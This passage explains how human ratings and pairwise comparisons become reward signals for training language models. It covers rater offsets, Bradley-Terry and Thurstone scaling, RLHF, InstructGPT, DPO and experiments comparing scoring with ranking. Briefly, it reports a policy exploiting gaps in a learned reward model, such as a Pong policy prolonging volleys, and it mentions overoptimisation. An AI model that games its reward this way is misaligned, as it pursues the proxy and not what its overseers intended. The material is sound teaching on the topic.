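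Their main evidence is that people's answers depend on what came before. People judge a stimulus to be closer to the previous one than it is, so they give too low a number to a tone that follows a quieter one. Stimuli further back have a smaller effect in the opposite direction, which fades over several trials. In one experiment, Ward and Lockhead asked people to guess without presenting any stimulus, and the guesses still leaned towards the answer people had just been told was correct.

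The effect also appears when people sort items into two categories. Stewart and Brown asked people to classify tones as high or low. The task would be trivial for anyone who could remember a single tone at the boundary, yet people were highly accurate only when comparing a tone with the previous one was enough to determine its category. *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli* also reports strong effects of the preceding items.

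Other psychologists dispute the explanation. In *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), Brown, Marley and Lacouture accepted that the model predicts most of the classic patterns in people's answers, but objected that it doesn't predict how long people take to answer. They also found that people were more accurate after large jumps, which the model could match only by fitting other results worse. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this improvement when fitted to individual trials, though it underestimates its size.

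Guest, Adelman and Kent tested the proposed process directly in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*. They showed people lines of eight different lengths, one at a time, and asked how big the jump was from the previous line. People did this badly, and their errors followed a different pattern from those in ordinary identification. When people instead matched a line to one of eight lines on the screen, the pattern was similar to identification, which suggests that they normally compare a stimulus with remembered examples. But Guest and colleagues acknowledge that models built on remembered examples don't yet reproduce the effects of previous items, and they call the matter contentious.

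Both camps accept the effects, which matter more than their cause to someone collecting ratings. A eulogy's score probably depends partly on the eulogies its rater read just before. Giving each rater a separate random order would stop this from favouring the same eulogies every time. The size of the effect for eulogies is unknown, since these experiments used tones and lines and usually told people the correct answer after each trial. Eulogies have no correct score, so raters can't get this feedback, and their scores could drift more.

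Absolute scores may also fail to separate the best items. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Benefits of Diversity* that these items may all receive the maximum score. This is a plausible argument rather than an experimental result. If they are right, the problem should get worse as training succeeds and more of the policy's eulogies get a 10.

### Repairs and what they need

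Developers can train raters before scoring begins. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), a project on finding insights in data charts, graduate students looked through the data and some examples, then reviewed a pilot set together and discussed what each criterion meant. According to the paper, this reduced ambiguity and made the raters more consistent. Such training needs criteria that people can explain to one another and a stable group of raters, so it is much less practical with thousands of people who each score a few outputs.

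Another solution is to define points on the scale with anchor examples, such as one eulogy that counts as a 3 and another that counts as an 8. Raters can consult the anchors as they work, or a program can use them afterwards to align the scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used anchors afterwards, with 150 Chinese paintings. Five experts for each type of painting scored the paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The team chose anchor paintings at different levels of the scale whose scores the experts nearly agreed on, and used them to convert the comparisons into scores.

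With the anchors, two different conversion methods gave scores that differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without them. The anchors therefore made the scale more stable, though the team notes that it is still a scale these experts agreed on, not a universal one. The method also needs items at each level that people already agree about.

A developer who can't change how people score can standardise the scores afterwards:

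standardised score = (rating − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

In the two-story example, rater 1 has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and rater 2 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula gives story A +1 and story B −1 for both raters, which removes the offset and the stretch. But if each rater has read only one story, both standard deviations are zero and the formula is undefined.

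Standardising also assumes that all raters received equally good work. If one rater gets five excellent eulogies and another gets five poor ones, both batches will average zero after standardising, and the best of the poor eulogies may score as high as the best of the excellent ones. John Langford, who chaired the programme of a large machine learning conference in 2012, tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

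Raj uses a more cautious correction. It fits a line for each rater, with that rater's own slope and offset, and then pulls both towards the average rater's. The weight on the rater's own slope is

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² measures how much slopes really vary between raters and V measures the uncertainty of this rater's slope. If V is three times τ², the weight is 0.25 and the result is mostly the average slope. People with few ratings have uncertain slopes, so the correction moves them furthest.

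Raj tested this on the scores from 0 to 100 that 1,394 people gave to chatbot responses. Using one line for everybody gave a root mean squared error of 25.52 points. Using a separate line for each person reduced this to 23.73, and pulling those lines towards the average reduced it to 23.33. Most of the error remained, including random error, differences in taste and the mistakes of the reward model, which picked the preferred response in only 64% of pairs from new users.

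The correction also depends on a record of who gave each score, and Raj required at least six scores from each person. Age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English were poor substitutes. Only gender had a reliable link to the offset, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation. The correction made predictions worse in tests with some other base models.

### Averaging, and its limits

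The simplest fix is to average several people's scores, which requires no model of the raters. Suppose, for illustration, that raters' offsets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that one eulogy is truly better than another by 1 point, and that we ignore all other errors. If a different person scores each eulogy, the difference between their offsets has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.12 points, and the worse eulogy scores higher about 32% of the time. With ten different people for each eulogy, that falls to about 7%, but this requires ten times as many ratings.

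*Aligning Human Sense* (2026), which builds reward models for generated video, averages several people's ratings and then corrects the average with a calibration model, because a single person's ratings were more prone to bias. Raters still disagreed strongly about some complex videos. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the raters share, such as giving every long eulogy an extra point.

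Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, asked what we can learn from scores if we assume only that each reviewer gives better items higher scores. One reviewer's 0.2 may mean the same as another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 means the same as the other's 0.9. In their setup, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random, and the task is to pick the better item from those scores.

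When two reviewers each score a different item, picking the item with the higher score can do no better than a coin toss. If all true values lie between 0 and 1, and one reviewer reports them exactly while the other adds 1, the second reviewer's item always gets the higher score. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. Comparing mean or median scores isn't guaranteed to beat guessing either, however many reviewers there are, if each scores only one item.

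Surprisingly, a rule that includes some chance is guaranteed to do better. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w) / 2, where for example w = gap / (1 + gap)

and gap is the distance between the two scores. Take the two stories again. If rater 1 reads A and rater 2 reads B, the scores are 8 and 3, the gap is 5, and the rule correctly picks A with probability 11/12. If they swap, A gets 5 and B gets 7. The gap is then 2, and the rule picks A with probability 1/6. The average is 13/24, or about 54%, whereas always picking the higher score would be right exactly half the time.

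The rule works because the gap is larger in the assignment that gives the right answer. Subtracting B's score from A's gives +5 in one assignment and −2 in the other. These differences add up to +3, the sum of rater 1's 1-point preference for A and rater 2's 2-point preference for A. This sum is positive whenever both raters prefer A, so if one difference is negative, the positive one must be larger in size.

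Wang and Shah present this as evidence against the common belief that uncalibrated scores contain no useful information beyond their order. They are right, but the practical gain is small. In a simulation with one biased reviewer, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. With two perfectly calibrated reviewers, it made about 25% fewer, but picking the higher score would have made none. The rule is compared with guessing only because no reviewer has seen both items. Under the same assumptions, one person who read both stories would order them correctly every time.

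### Error and taste

All of these repairs treat disagreement as error, but the two daughters want different eulogies for their grandmother. One wants the story about the runaway dog, and gives the version with it a 9 and the version without it a 5. Her sister gives them 3 and 7. Each version averages 6, which describes neither woman's opinion. Standardising gives +1 and −1 for the first daughter and −1 and +1 for her sister, so they disagree as completely as before. Adjusting offset or stretch can't help, because it never reverses the order of a person's scores. The equation therefore needs a separate value of q_i for each person.

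*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear instructions or mistakes, and as signal when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Better instructions can remove some of the noise. If the daughters disagreed because one imagined the eulogy at a funeral and the other at a family dinner, instructions that named the occasion would settle it. If they still disagreed after that, further calibration would hide a real difference between them.

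One way to separate the two is to ask the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of chatbot answers, then repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Because they chose between answers instead of scoring them, offsets and stretch in how they use a scale can't explain the changes.

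Suppose each person has a fixed preference and reports it correctly with the same probability p. Two reports agree if both are correct or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8. Two people with identical tastes would then also agree only 68% of the time. Random error alone could therefore explain this level of agreement between raters, though a developer who saw it might conclude that their tastes differ.

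Repeating the question can't identify every error, though. A rater who always mistakes length for care will give the same verdict twice, and so will the daughter who loves the dog story. Training could correct that rater. But if it also taught the daughter to score the dog story as her sister does, the ratings would agree more and the developer would know less about what the daughter wants.

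## How do comparisons become a numerical reward?

A person who compares two eulogies is equally generous or harsh to both, so the offset that distorts absolute scores cancels out. But a comparison produces only a choice, while training requires a number for every output, including outputs that nobody has compared. Psychologists and statisticians developed methods for turning choices into numbers long before language models existed, for use with handwriting, chess and food.

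### From inconsistent choices to a scale

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used the inconsistency in people's choices to build a numerical scale. Someone who compares the same two samples of handwriting on several occasions will sometimes prefer the first and sometimes the second. Thurstone supposed that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time, and that the person picks whichever makes the better impression. The closer the two samples are in quality, the more often the worse one is chosen, so how often people choose the first sample shows how far apart the two are.

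Thurstone defined his scale so that the impressions of each sample follow a bell curve. In the simplest version, which he called Case V, all the curves have the same width, and the distance between two samples is

S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x₁₂

Here x₁₂ is the share of choices converted into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 75% becomes 0.67. The 1.414 is the square root of 2, which appears because both impressions vary. A sample chosen 75% of the time is about 0.95 units better, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single curve. The scale has no natural zero, so Thurstone gave one sample the value 0 and measured the others relative to it. He called the scale "at best an artificial construct". He also noted that a judge in a generous mood sees more excellence in both samples at once.

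The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to taste tests, in which judges tire quickly and find it easier to consider a few samples at a time. The formula gives every item a positive strength, and the chance that A wins is A's share of the combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

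An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used this formula for chess players in the late 1920s (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*), but Bradley and Terry did not know that.

A reward can be negative, and a strength can't, so reward models use the logarithm of the strength. If A's strength is exp(r_A) and B's is exp(r_B), then

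P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives the usual form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted probability that the higher-scored response is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. If a generous judge raises both scores equally, that offset therefore cancels here too.

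The Bradley–Terry model and Thurstone's nearly always give similar results. A paper by Hamilton, Tawn and Firth addresses why someone might choose Bradley–Terry, and collects more than twenty derivations of it. One starts from Thurstone's assumption that impressions fluctuate, but replaces his bell curve with a curve of another shape.

### Fitting scores to choices

To fit the scores, a program starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. For each comparison, it computes

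loss = −ln P(the choice the person made)

and it tries to make the average, known as the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible. A choice to which the formula gave a 75% chance adds 0.29 to the total. A choice to which it gave 25% adds 1.39, so confident mistakes are expensive.

Suppose four readers compare eulogies A and B, and three choose A. Each comparison moves the gap r_A − r_B toward that reader's choice, by an amount proportional to 1 − P(the choice). When the scores are equal, each choice has a probability of 50%, so the three readers who chose A contribute 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the fourth contributes 0.5 in the opposite direction. The gap widens until the formula gives A a 75% chance, when the three readers' contribution of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 cancels the fourth's 0.75.

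If all four readers choose A, the gap between the two answers' scores keeps widening during training, because a larger gap always lowers the loss. Hamilton and colleagues state that, in general, scores stay finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, at least one item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Data for reward models fall far short of this condition, since most answers appear in only one comparison. A reward model avoids the problem by computing its scores from the text. The parameters that raise the score of one plain, specific eulogy also raise the scores of similar eulogies, some of which will have lost their comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that developers usually train on each comparison only once, so that the model doesn't memorise individual verdicts.

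### Three eulogies

Suppose readers prefer eulogy A to eulogy B 75% of the time, and B to a third eulogy, C, two times in three. The odds for A over B are 3 to 1, so the difference between their scores, r_A − r_B, is ln 3, or about 1.10. The odds for B over C are 2 to 1, so r_B − r_C is ln 2, or about 0.69. If C's score is 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.79. The gap between A and C is ln 3 + ln 2 = ln 6, so the model predicts odds of 6 to 1 that readers will choose A over C, or 85.7% of the time, although nobody has compared the two. Thurstone's Case V predicts 86.5%.

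Adding the gaps amounts to multiplying the odds, and Hamilton and colleagues give an intuitive argument for doing so. In their example, someone can compare A with C only through B. They count A as the winner if A beats B and B beats C, which has probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. They count C as the winner if both results go the other way, which has probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Otherwise they reserve judgement. The odds for A over C are therefore 1/2 to 1/12, or 6 to 1. The mathematician Thomas Jech claimed in 1983 that this was the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, a claim Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold".

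Real data can follow the rule closely. In a taste test that Bradley analyzes, tasters compared every pair of four versions of a product except the third and fourth. They preferred the second version to the first in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the fitted model gives 116. A statistical test found no evidence against the model. For the missing pair, the fitted strengths of 0.229 and 0.143 imply the third version would win about 62% of the time.

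Now suppose readers also compare A with C and choose A only 60% of the time. With ten comparisons this might be luck, since a true rate of 6/7 would produce six or fewer choices of A about 4% of the time. With a hundred comparisons, luck is no longer a plausible explanation, and no three scores can reproduce all three percentages. The program still returns scores. If readers compared every pair equally often, the best fit predicts 65% for A over B, 56% for B over C and 70% for A over C. All three predictions differ from the observed percentages, and the model predicts that readers choose A more often against C than against B, when they chose it less often.

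The impressions that some eulogies make may vary more than others, but this uneven variation can't explain our result. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, which applies the same law, illustrates the effect with three specimens. The second beats the first and the third beats the second equally often, 71% of the time, although one gap on the scale is one and a half times the other. In our case, if impressions follow bell curves on a single scale, uneven variation could lower the prediction for A over C from 86%, but never below 67%, the smaller of the other two rates.

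A more likely cause is that readers judge different pairs by different qualities. When the model failed to fit data on food, Bradley often found that some items had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have influenced comparisons involving those items. Perhaps A and C both tell the story about the dog and B does not. Readers would then choose between A and C by how well they tell it, but use other qualities to compare either one with B.

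Differences in taste can also produce percentages that no single set of scores fits, even when every reader is consistent. Suppose that, of 60 readers, 36 rank the eulogies A, B, C; 11 rank them C, B, A; 9 rank them C, A, B; and 4 rank them B, C, A. Then 45 readers (75%) prefer A to B, 40 (two-thirds) prefer B to C, and 36 (60%) prefer A to C.

Bradley and Terry's own paper contained a small example of this, which Bradley repeats. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, each tasting every pair five times. The first judge preferred the first diet in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second preferred it in seven of ten. With both judges' results combined, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which looks like no real difference.

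### What the choices leave open

Adding 100 to all three eulogies' scores would leave every prediction unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine scores only up to a constant, and for a language model each prompt has its own constant, because people normally compare two answers to the same prompt. A developer could add 5 to the score of every eulogy and subtract 2 from the score of every recipe without changing the loss, so the data don't show that a eulogy that scores 3 is better than a recipe that scores 1. Bradley requires the comparisons in an experiment to be connected, meaning that every group of items has at least one comparison with the rest, but the answers to different prompts form unconnected groups. A reward model that scores all of them will still end up with some constant for each prompt, but people's comparisons don't determine those constants.

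This usually does no harm in training. GRPO subtracts the average score for each prompt, which also removes the constant. The constant matters if a developer applies one cutoff to all prompts. For example, throwing away every answer that scores below zero could discard good recipes and keep bad eulogies.

The scale of the reward depends on how consistently people choose. If half of the readers had chosen between A and B by tossing a coin, A would have won 62.5% of the comparisons instead of 75%, and the gap would be 0.51 instead of 1.10, though the eulogies would be the same. Careless raters therefore produce a reward with smaller gaps. When training subtracts a penalty for changing the model, smaller gaps have less influence relative to the penalty, so the developer may have to adjust the penalty's weight.

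### Learning a backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought this approach to modern reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or express as a formula. Since training can involve thousands of hours of experience, they had people compare only a small part of it, then trained a reward model on those comparisons to score the rest.

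The person watches two video clips of the system's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and says which is better. They can also call the clips equally good or say they can't compare them. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, which pulls their scores together, and the program discards pairs that the person can't compare. The reward model gives each moment a reward and adds up the rewards over each clip. The Bradley–Terry formula applies to the two totals, so the model can use judgements of whole clips to learn rewards for single moments.

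Three processes run at the same time:

- The policy acts in its environment and learns to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
- A program picks pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to the person.
- The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far, and passes its updated parameters to the first process.

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and averaged their predictions. They asked the person to compare the pairs for which these predictions differed most, though in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, because people occasionally slip even when one clip is obviously better. Under this assumption no choice has a probability below 5%, so a single slip can't distort the scores much. It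 also means that if A wins 75% of the time, the gap between the two clips' scores is 1.25 instead of 1.10, because the random answers hide part of the preference.

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a model ant walk, a person answered 700 queries per task. Most of these people were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they took 3 to 5 seconds per query. The trained systems performed nearly as well as those that learned from the true reward. To measure the effect of human error, the researchers also had a program answer the queries by looking up the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. The exception was the ant task, where human answers were better, apparently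 because the instructions told people to prefer an upright robot.

The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human queries each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback did better than the reinforcement learning method it was compared with, which rarely overtook a car by luck. The people giving feedback rewarded any progress towards overtaking, so the system could learn before it succeeded.

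In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 queries, which the researchers answered themselves in less than an hour. There was no score to compare this result with. It is hard to see how anyone would write a formula that rewards a backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like one.

The team then removed or replaced parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited what it had missed. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long volleys. A reward model's scores are less reliable for behaviour that nobody has judged, and a policy keeps producing such behaviour as it improves.

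In another variation, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparisons with the true total reward of each clip, which the reward model learned to predict by minimising squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. On Atari, the two methods gave clearly different results in individual games, but neither was consistently better. The researchers suggest that rewards in the robotics tasks are hard to predict because their size varies greatly, whereas on Atari they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign.

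A program that knew the true reward produced every label in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether people are more reliable at giving comparisons or scores. Exact scores also contain all the information in the comparisons, since anyone with two scores can see which is higher. Comparisons worked better because they were easier to fit. Christiano and colleagues write that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, and that this was their main reason for using comparisons, but they report this as their experience and not as a measured result.

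Testing with faultless labels also made the method look more robust than it is. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested two leading methods with simulated teachers that had human weaknesses. One teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, and another chose at random with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry formula. Both methods did fairly well with correct labels but often did poorly with these two teachers. On a difficult task in which a four-legged robot had to walk, a teacher that could answer "equal" and another that could answer "can't compare" both produced better results than a teacher that always picked the better clip.

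### From video clips to written answers

Five years later, OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into a model that followed instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe three steps in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had selected through a screening test, wrote example answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked several of the resulting model's answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Third, the model wrote new answers, and PPO trained it to write answers that the reward model scored higher. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

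Few of the prompts had answers that a program could check. In the reward model's data, 45.6% of prompts asked the language model to generate text, such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal, and 11.2% asked it to brainstorm. Only 2.6% were questions whose answers were in a supplied text.

OpenAI split each ranking of four to nine answers into pairs. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons. The pairs are not independent, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that mixing them all together made the reward model overfit. OpenAI therefore kept the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses, which also stopped a prompt with 36 pairs from counting six times as much as a prompt with 6. Ranking also hides contradictions, because someone who judges each pair separately may prefer A to B, B to C and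 C to A, which is impossible to express when putting the three in order.

Some developers, including those behind the Starling chat models, fit the whole ranking at once with the Plackett–Luce model. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. Our three eulogies have strengths of 6, 2 and 1, so the chance of the ranking A, B, C is 6/9 × 2/3 = 4/9. With only two items, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry.

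The third step also includes the β × KL penalty, which here penalizes the policy for moving away from the model that imitated the contractors. This penalty matters more than it does with verifiers. The contractors mostly ranked answers from models that had only been through the first step, so the reward model's scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from those models. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by collecting comparisons throughout training. OpenAI could do the same by repeating the second and third steps with answers from the newest model, and some of its comparisons did come from later models.

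The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. A large gain is unsurprising, because InstructGPT was trained to satisfy much the same preferences that these tests measured. But contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues note that the method fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

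Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, leaves out the separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra behind it. The ideal result of training with a reward r and a penalty of weight β is a policy π whose probability for each answer is the starting model's probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β × ln(π / π_ref) + β × ln Z, where π_ref is the starting model's probability for the answer and Z is the rescaling factor. Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. The resulting loss contains only the two models' probabilities, and ordinary training can reduce it directly from the comparisons. If β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that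 of the other, the implied reward gap is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports results as good as or better than those of existing methods, including PPO, with almost no tuning. It leaves open how well the method copes with answers unlike those in the comparisons, and whether it suffers from overoptimisation.

### Is Bradley–Terry the right formula?

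DPO removes the reward model but keeps the assumption about how people choose. Some researchers have tried to drop that assumption too. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes one such method, Identity Policy Optimization, which trains on pairwise preferences without assuming a reward model.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) examine the formula in the most detail in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, and they both question and defend it. They question whether reward modelling supplies enough data. The formula suits players who meet often, so it works well for public chatbot leaderboards. One leaderboard ranked 130 models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 matches per model. In reward modelling, each answer is a player, and it typically plays once. N answers therefore give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes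 at least on the order of N × log N. For 60,000 answers, that gives 30,000 comparisons, while the theoretical minimum is about 660,000, ignoring constant factors.

Their defence is that a reward model predicts scores from features of the text instead of estimating each one separately. They prove that a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss will come close to the true differences in reward if it has enough comparisons. The guarantee is strongest for pairs of answers that are close in quality. The proof assumes that a fixed list of numbers captures everything relevant about an answer and that the reward varies smoothly with those numbers. The guaranteed rate of improvement slows as the list gets longer, and language models use lists of thousands of numbers. The proof also assumes that people choose according to the formula. It therefore addresses the worry about sparse data, at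 least in principle, but not the eulogies for which A beat C only 60% of the time.

Sun and colleagues then argue that developers don't need the formula, because any scores that put answers in the right order will serve. They propose a simpler method, in which an ordinary classifier takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. Their argument is sound if the developer only wants to pick the best of several answers, but it is less convincing for training that increases the average reward. In the earlier example of the plain and daring styles of eulogy, squaring the rewards kept every eulogy in the same order but still made the worse style score higher on average.

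John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem in the 1940s showing that a single number can represent a person's preferences if those preferences are complete, are never circular and meet two further conditions. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Nathan Lambert thinks that developers rely on this theorem to justify a numerical reward, and that essentially none of its conditions hold. People's preferences drift while they are labelling, depend on how someone frames the question, are sometimes circular, and combine many qualities that the reward reduces to one number.

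He is probably right about the conditions, but a formula with false assumptions can still predict well. Bradley reported after long experience that his model usually fitted data on food and consumer products. It is harder to find out whether it fits people's choices between chatbot answers. Bradley thought statisticians should check a model whenever they can. The check compares predicted percentages with observed ones, so it needs many verdicts on the same pairs, and the pairs must link up, as A, B and C do. A dataset in which each answer appears in only one comparison meets neither requirement, and a reward model fitted to it could be as wrong as the scores for the three eulogies without anyone noticing.

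## Do people compare more reliably than they score?

A reward fitted to people's choices can be only as good as those choices. Developers ask for comparisons largely because they believe that people compare more reliably than they score. Christiano and colleagues based this claim only on their experience. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) gives a related reason for the popularity of comparisons, the assumption that people find comparing easier than scoring. Others have tested whether comparisons are more reliable, with conflicting results.

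Some of the conflict comes from the word "reliable". It can mean that a judgement matches a known fact, that the same person would repeat it, or that other people agree with it. Two raters who both assume that a longer answer is a more careful one will agree with each other even when they are wrong.

Offsets cancel when a person compares two eulogies, but they also cancel when she scores both, so this doesn't show that comparing is more reliable either. Comparing is more reliable only if she makes fewer mistakes when she chooses between the eulogies than when she scores each one and a program picks the higher score.

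### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, who earned 20 cents each, and randomly assigned each person to score or compare. In one task, the scorers estimated the distance between two cities, while the others said which of two distances was longer. The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers from the same person was higher. A tie counted as half an error.

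| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time when comparing | Time when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
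| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

People made fewer errors in every task when comparing than when scoring, and their median time for a whole task was between 27% and 73% of the median for scoring. The largest difference in errors was for distances, where the scores gave the wrong order 46% of the time, hardly better than chance.

The last two tasks have no right answers, so their "error" is the rate at which people's answers conflicted. These tasks are the most like judging eulogies, and comparing helped less with them than with distances, circles or notes. If everyone agreed on the true order of the taglines and reported it with the same accuracy, a conflict rate of 29% would mean that each person was wrong about 18% of the time, and 31% would mean about 19%. With roughly 50 people in each format, a difference that small could well be luck. For search results,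 the same calculation gives 13% and 16%.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring both in their heads and checking which score is higher. If people did, scores should have been at least as good as comparisons in these results, because anyone with two scores can work out which is higher and, according to information theory, processing data can't add information to it.

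Offset and stretch can't explain the errors in the converted scores, because each pair of scores came from one person. The errors more likely arise when people turn an impression into a number. Someone who pictures a map may see at once that one route is longer than another, but to score the routes they have to convert each to miles, and they can make a different mistake each time. This explanation fits most of the table. Comparing helped most with miles, areas and sound frequencies, which people rarely estimate, and less with ages, which they estimate often. A tagline's score has no true unit to get wrong, which may be why comparing helped so little with taglines.

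### How much better does a comparison have to be?

Fewer errors alone don't make comparisons better than scores, because each comparison also contains less information. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, 2015) note that a comparison provides at most one bit, while a score can take many values. If all ten readers prefer eulogy A to eulogy B, we know A is better but have little idea how much better.

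Suppose a reader's score for a eulogy has a random error with variance σ². The difference between two of her scores then has an error variance of 2σ². If she compared two eulogies by subtracting the same hidden scores and reported only which was higher, we would lose the size of the difference. For eulogies of nearly equal quality, 100 such comparisons would measure the gap about as precisely as 64 pairs of scores (the exact ratio is 2/π). Comparing therefore has to reduce the error variance of the difference by about 36% to be as precise as scoring.

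Comparisons lose more information when the eulogies are far apart in quality. If the true gap is twice the standard deviation of the error, readers choose the better eulogy about 98% of the time, and 100 comparisons give only as much information about the size of the gap as 13 pairs of scores. More careful readers would make this worse, since they would agree even more often and we would learn even less about the size of the gap from their choices.

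Shah and colleagues derived more general formulas for d items and n judgements spread evenly among them. They looked for the method of estimation whose average squared error is smallest in the worst case. With scores, the error per item is

d × σ_s² / n

where σ_s² is the variance of the noise in a score. With comparisons that follow Thurstone's Case V, the error lies between

0.0008 × κ × d × σ_c² / n and (5 / κ²) × d × σ_c² / n

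where σ_c² is the variance of the noise in a comparison. The number κ is at most 1/4, and it gets smaller as the items spread further apart relative to the noise.

In all of these expressions, the error is inversely proportional to n, so which format is better depends on the noise in a single judgement, not on how many judgements are collected. In the 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues proved similar bounds for a wider family of models that includes Bradley–Terry.

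The formulas show that a threshold exists, but not where it is. Even at κ's most favourable value of 1/4, 5/κ² is 80, so comparisons are guaranteed to do better only if the noise in scores has a standard deviation at least about nine times that of the noise in comparisons. Scores are guaranteed to do better only if their noise is less than about a seventieth of the noise in comparisons. Almost any real case will fall in between, where the theorem doesn't determine which method is better.

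Shah and colleagues therefore advise collecting a few comparisons and scores on items with known answers and measuring the noise in each. This is good advice for a task such as estimating distances, but a developer training a model to write eulogies has no known answers and can only measure how much people agree.

They also checked how well each format recovers the true values when several people's judgements are combined. For three of the tasks, they repeatedly drew five people from each format, fitted values to their answers and rescaled everything to run from −1 to 1. The average squared error for distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, scores had a slightly lower error, 0.350 against 0.358, but this difference was tiny compared with the variation between draws.

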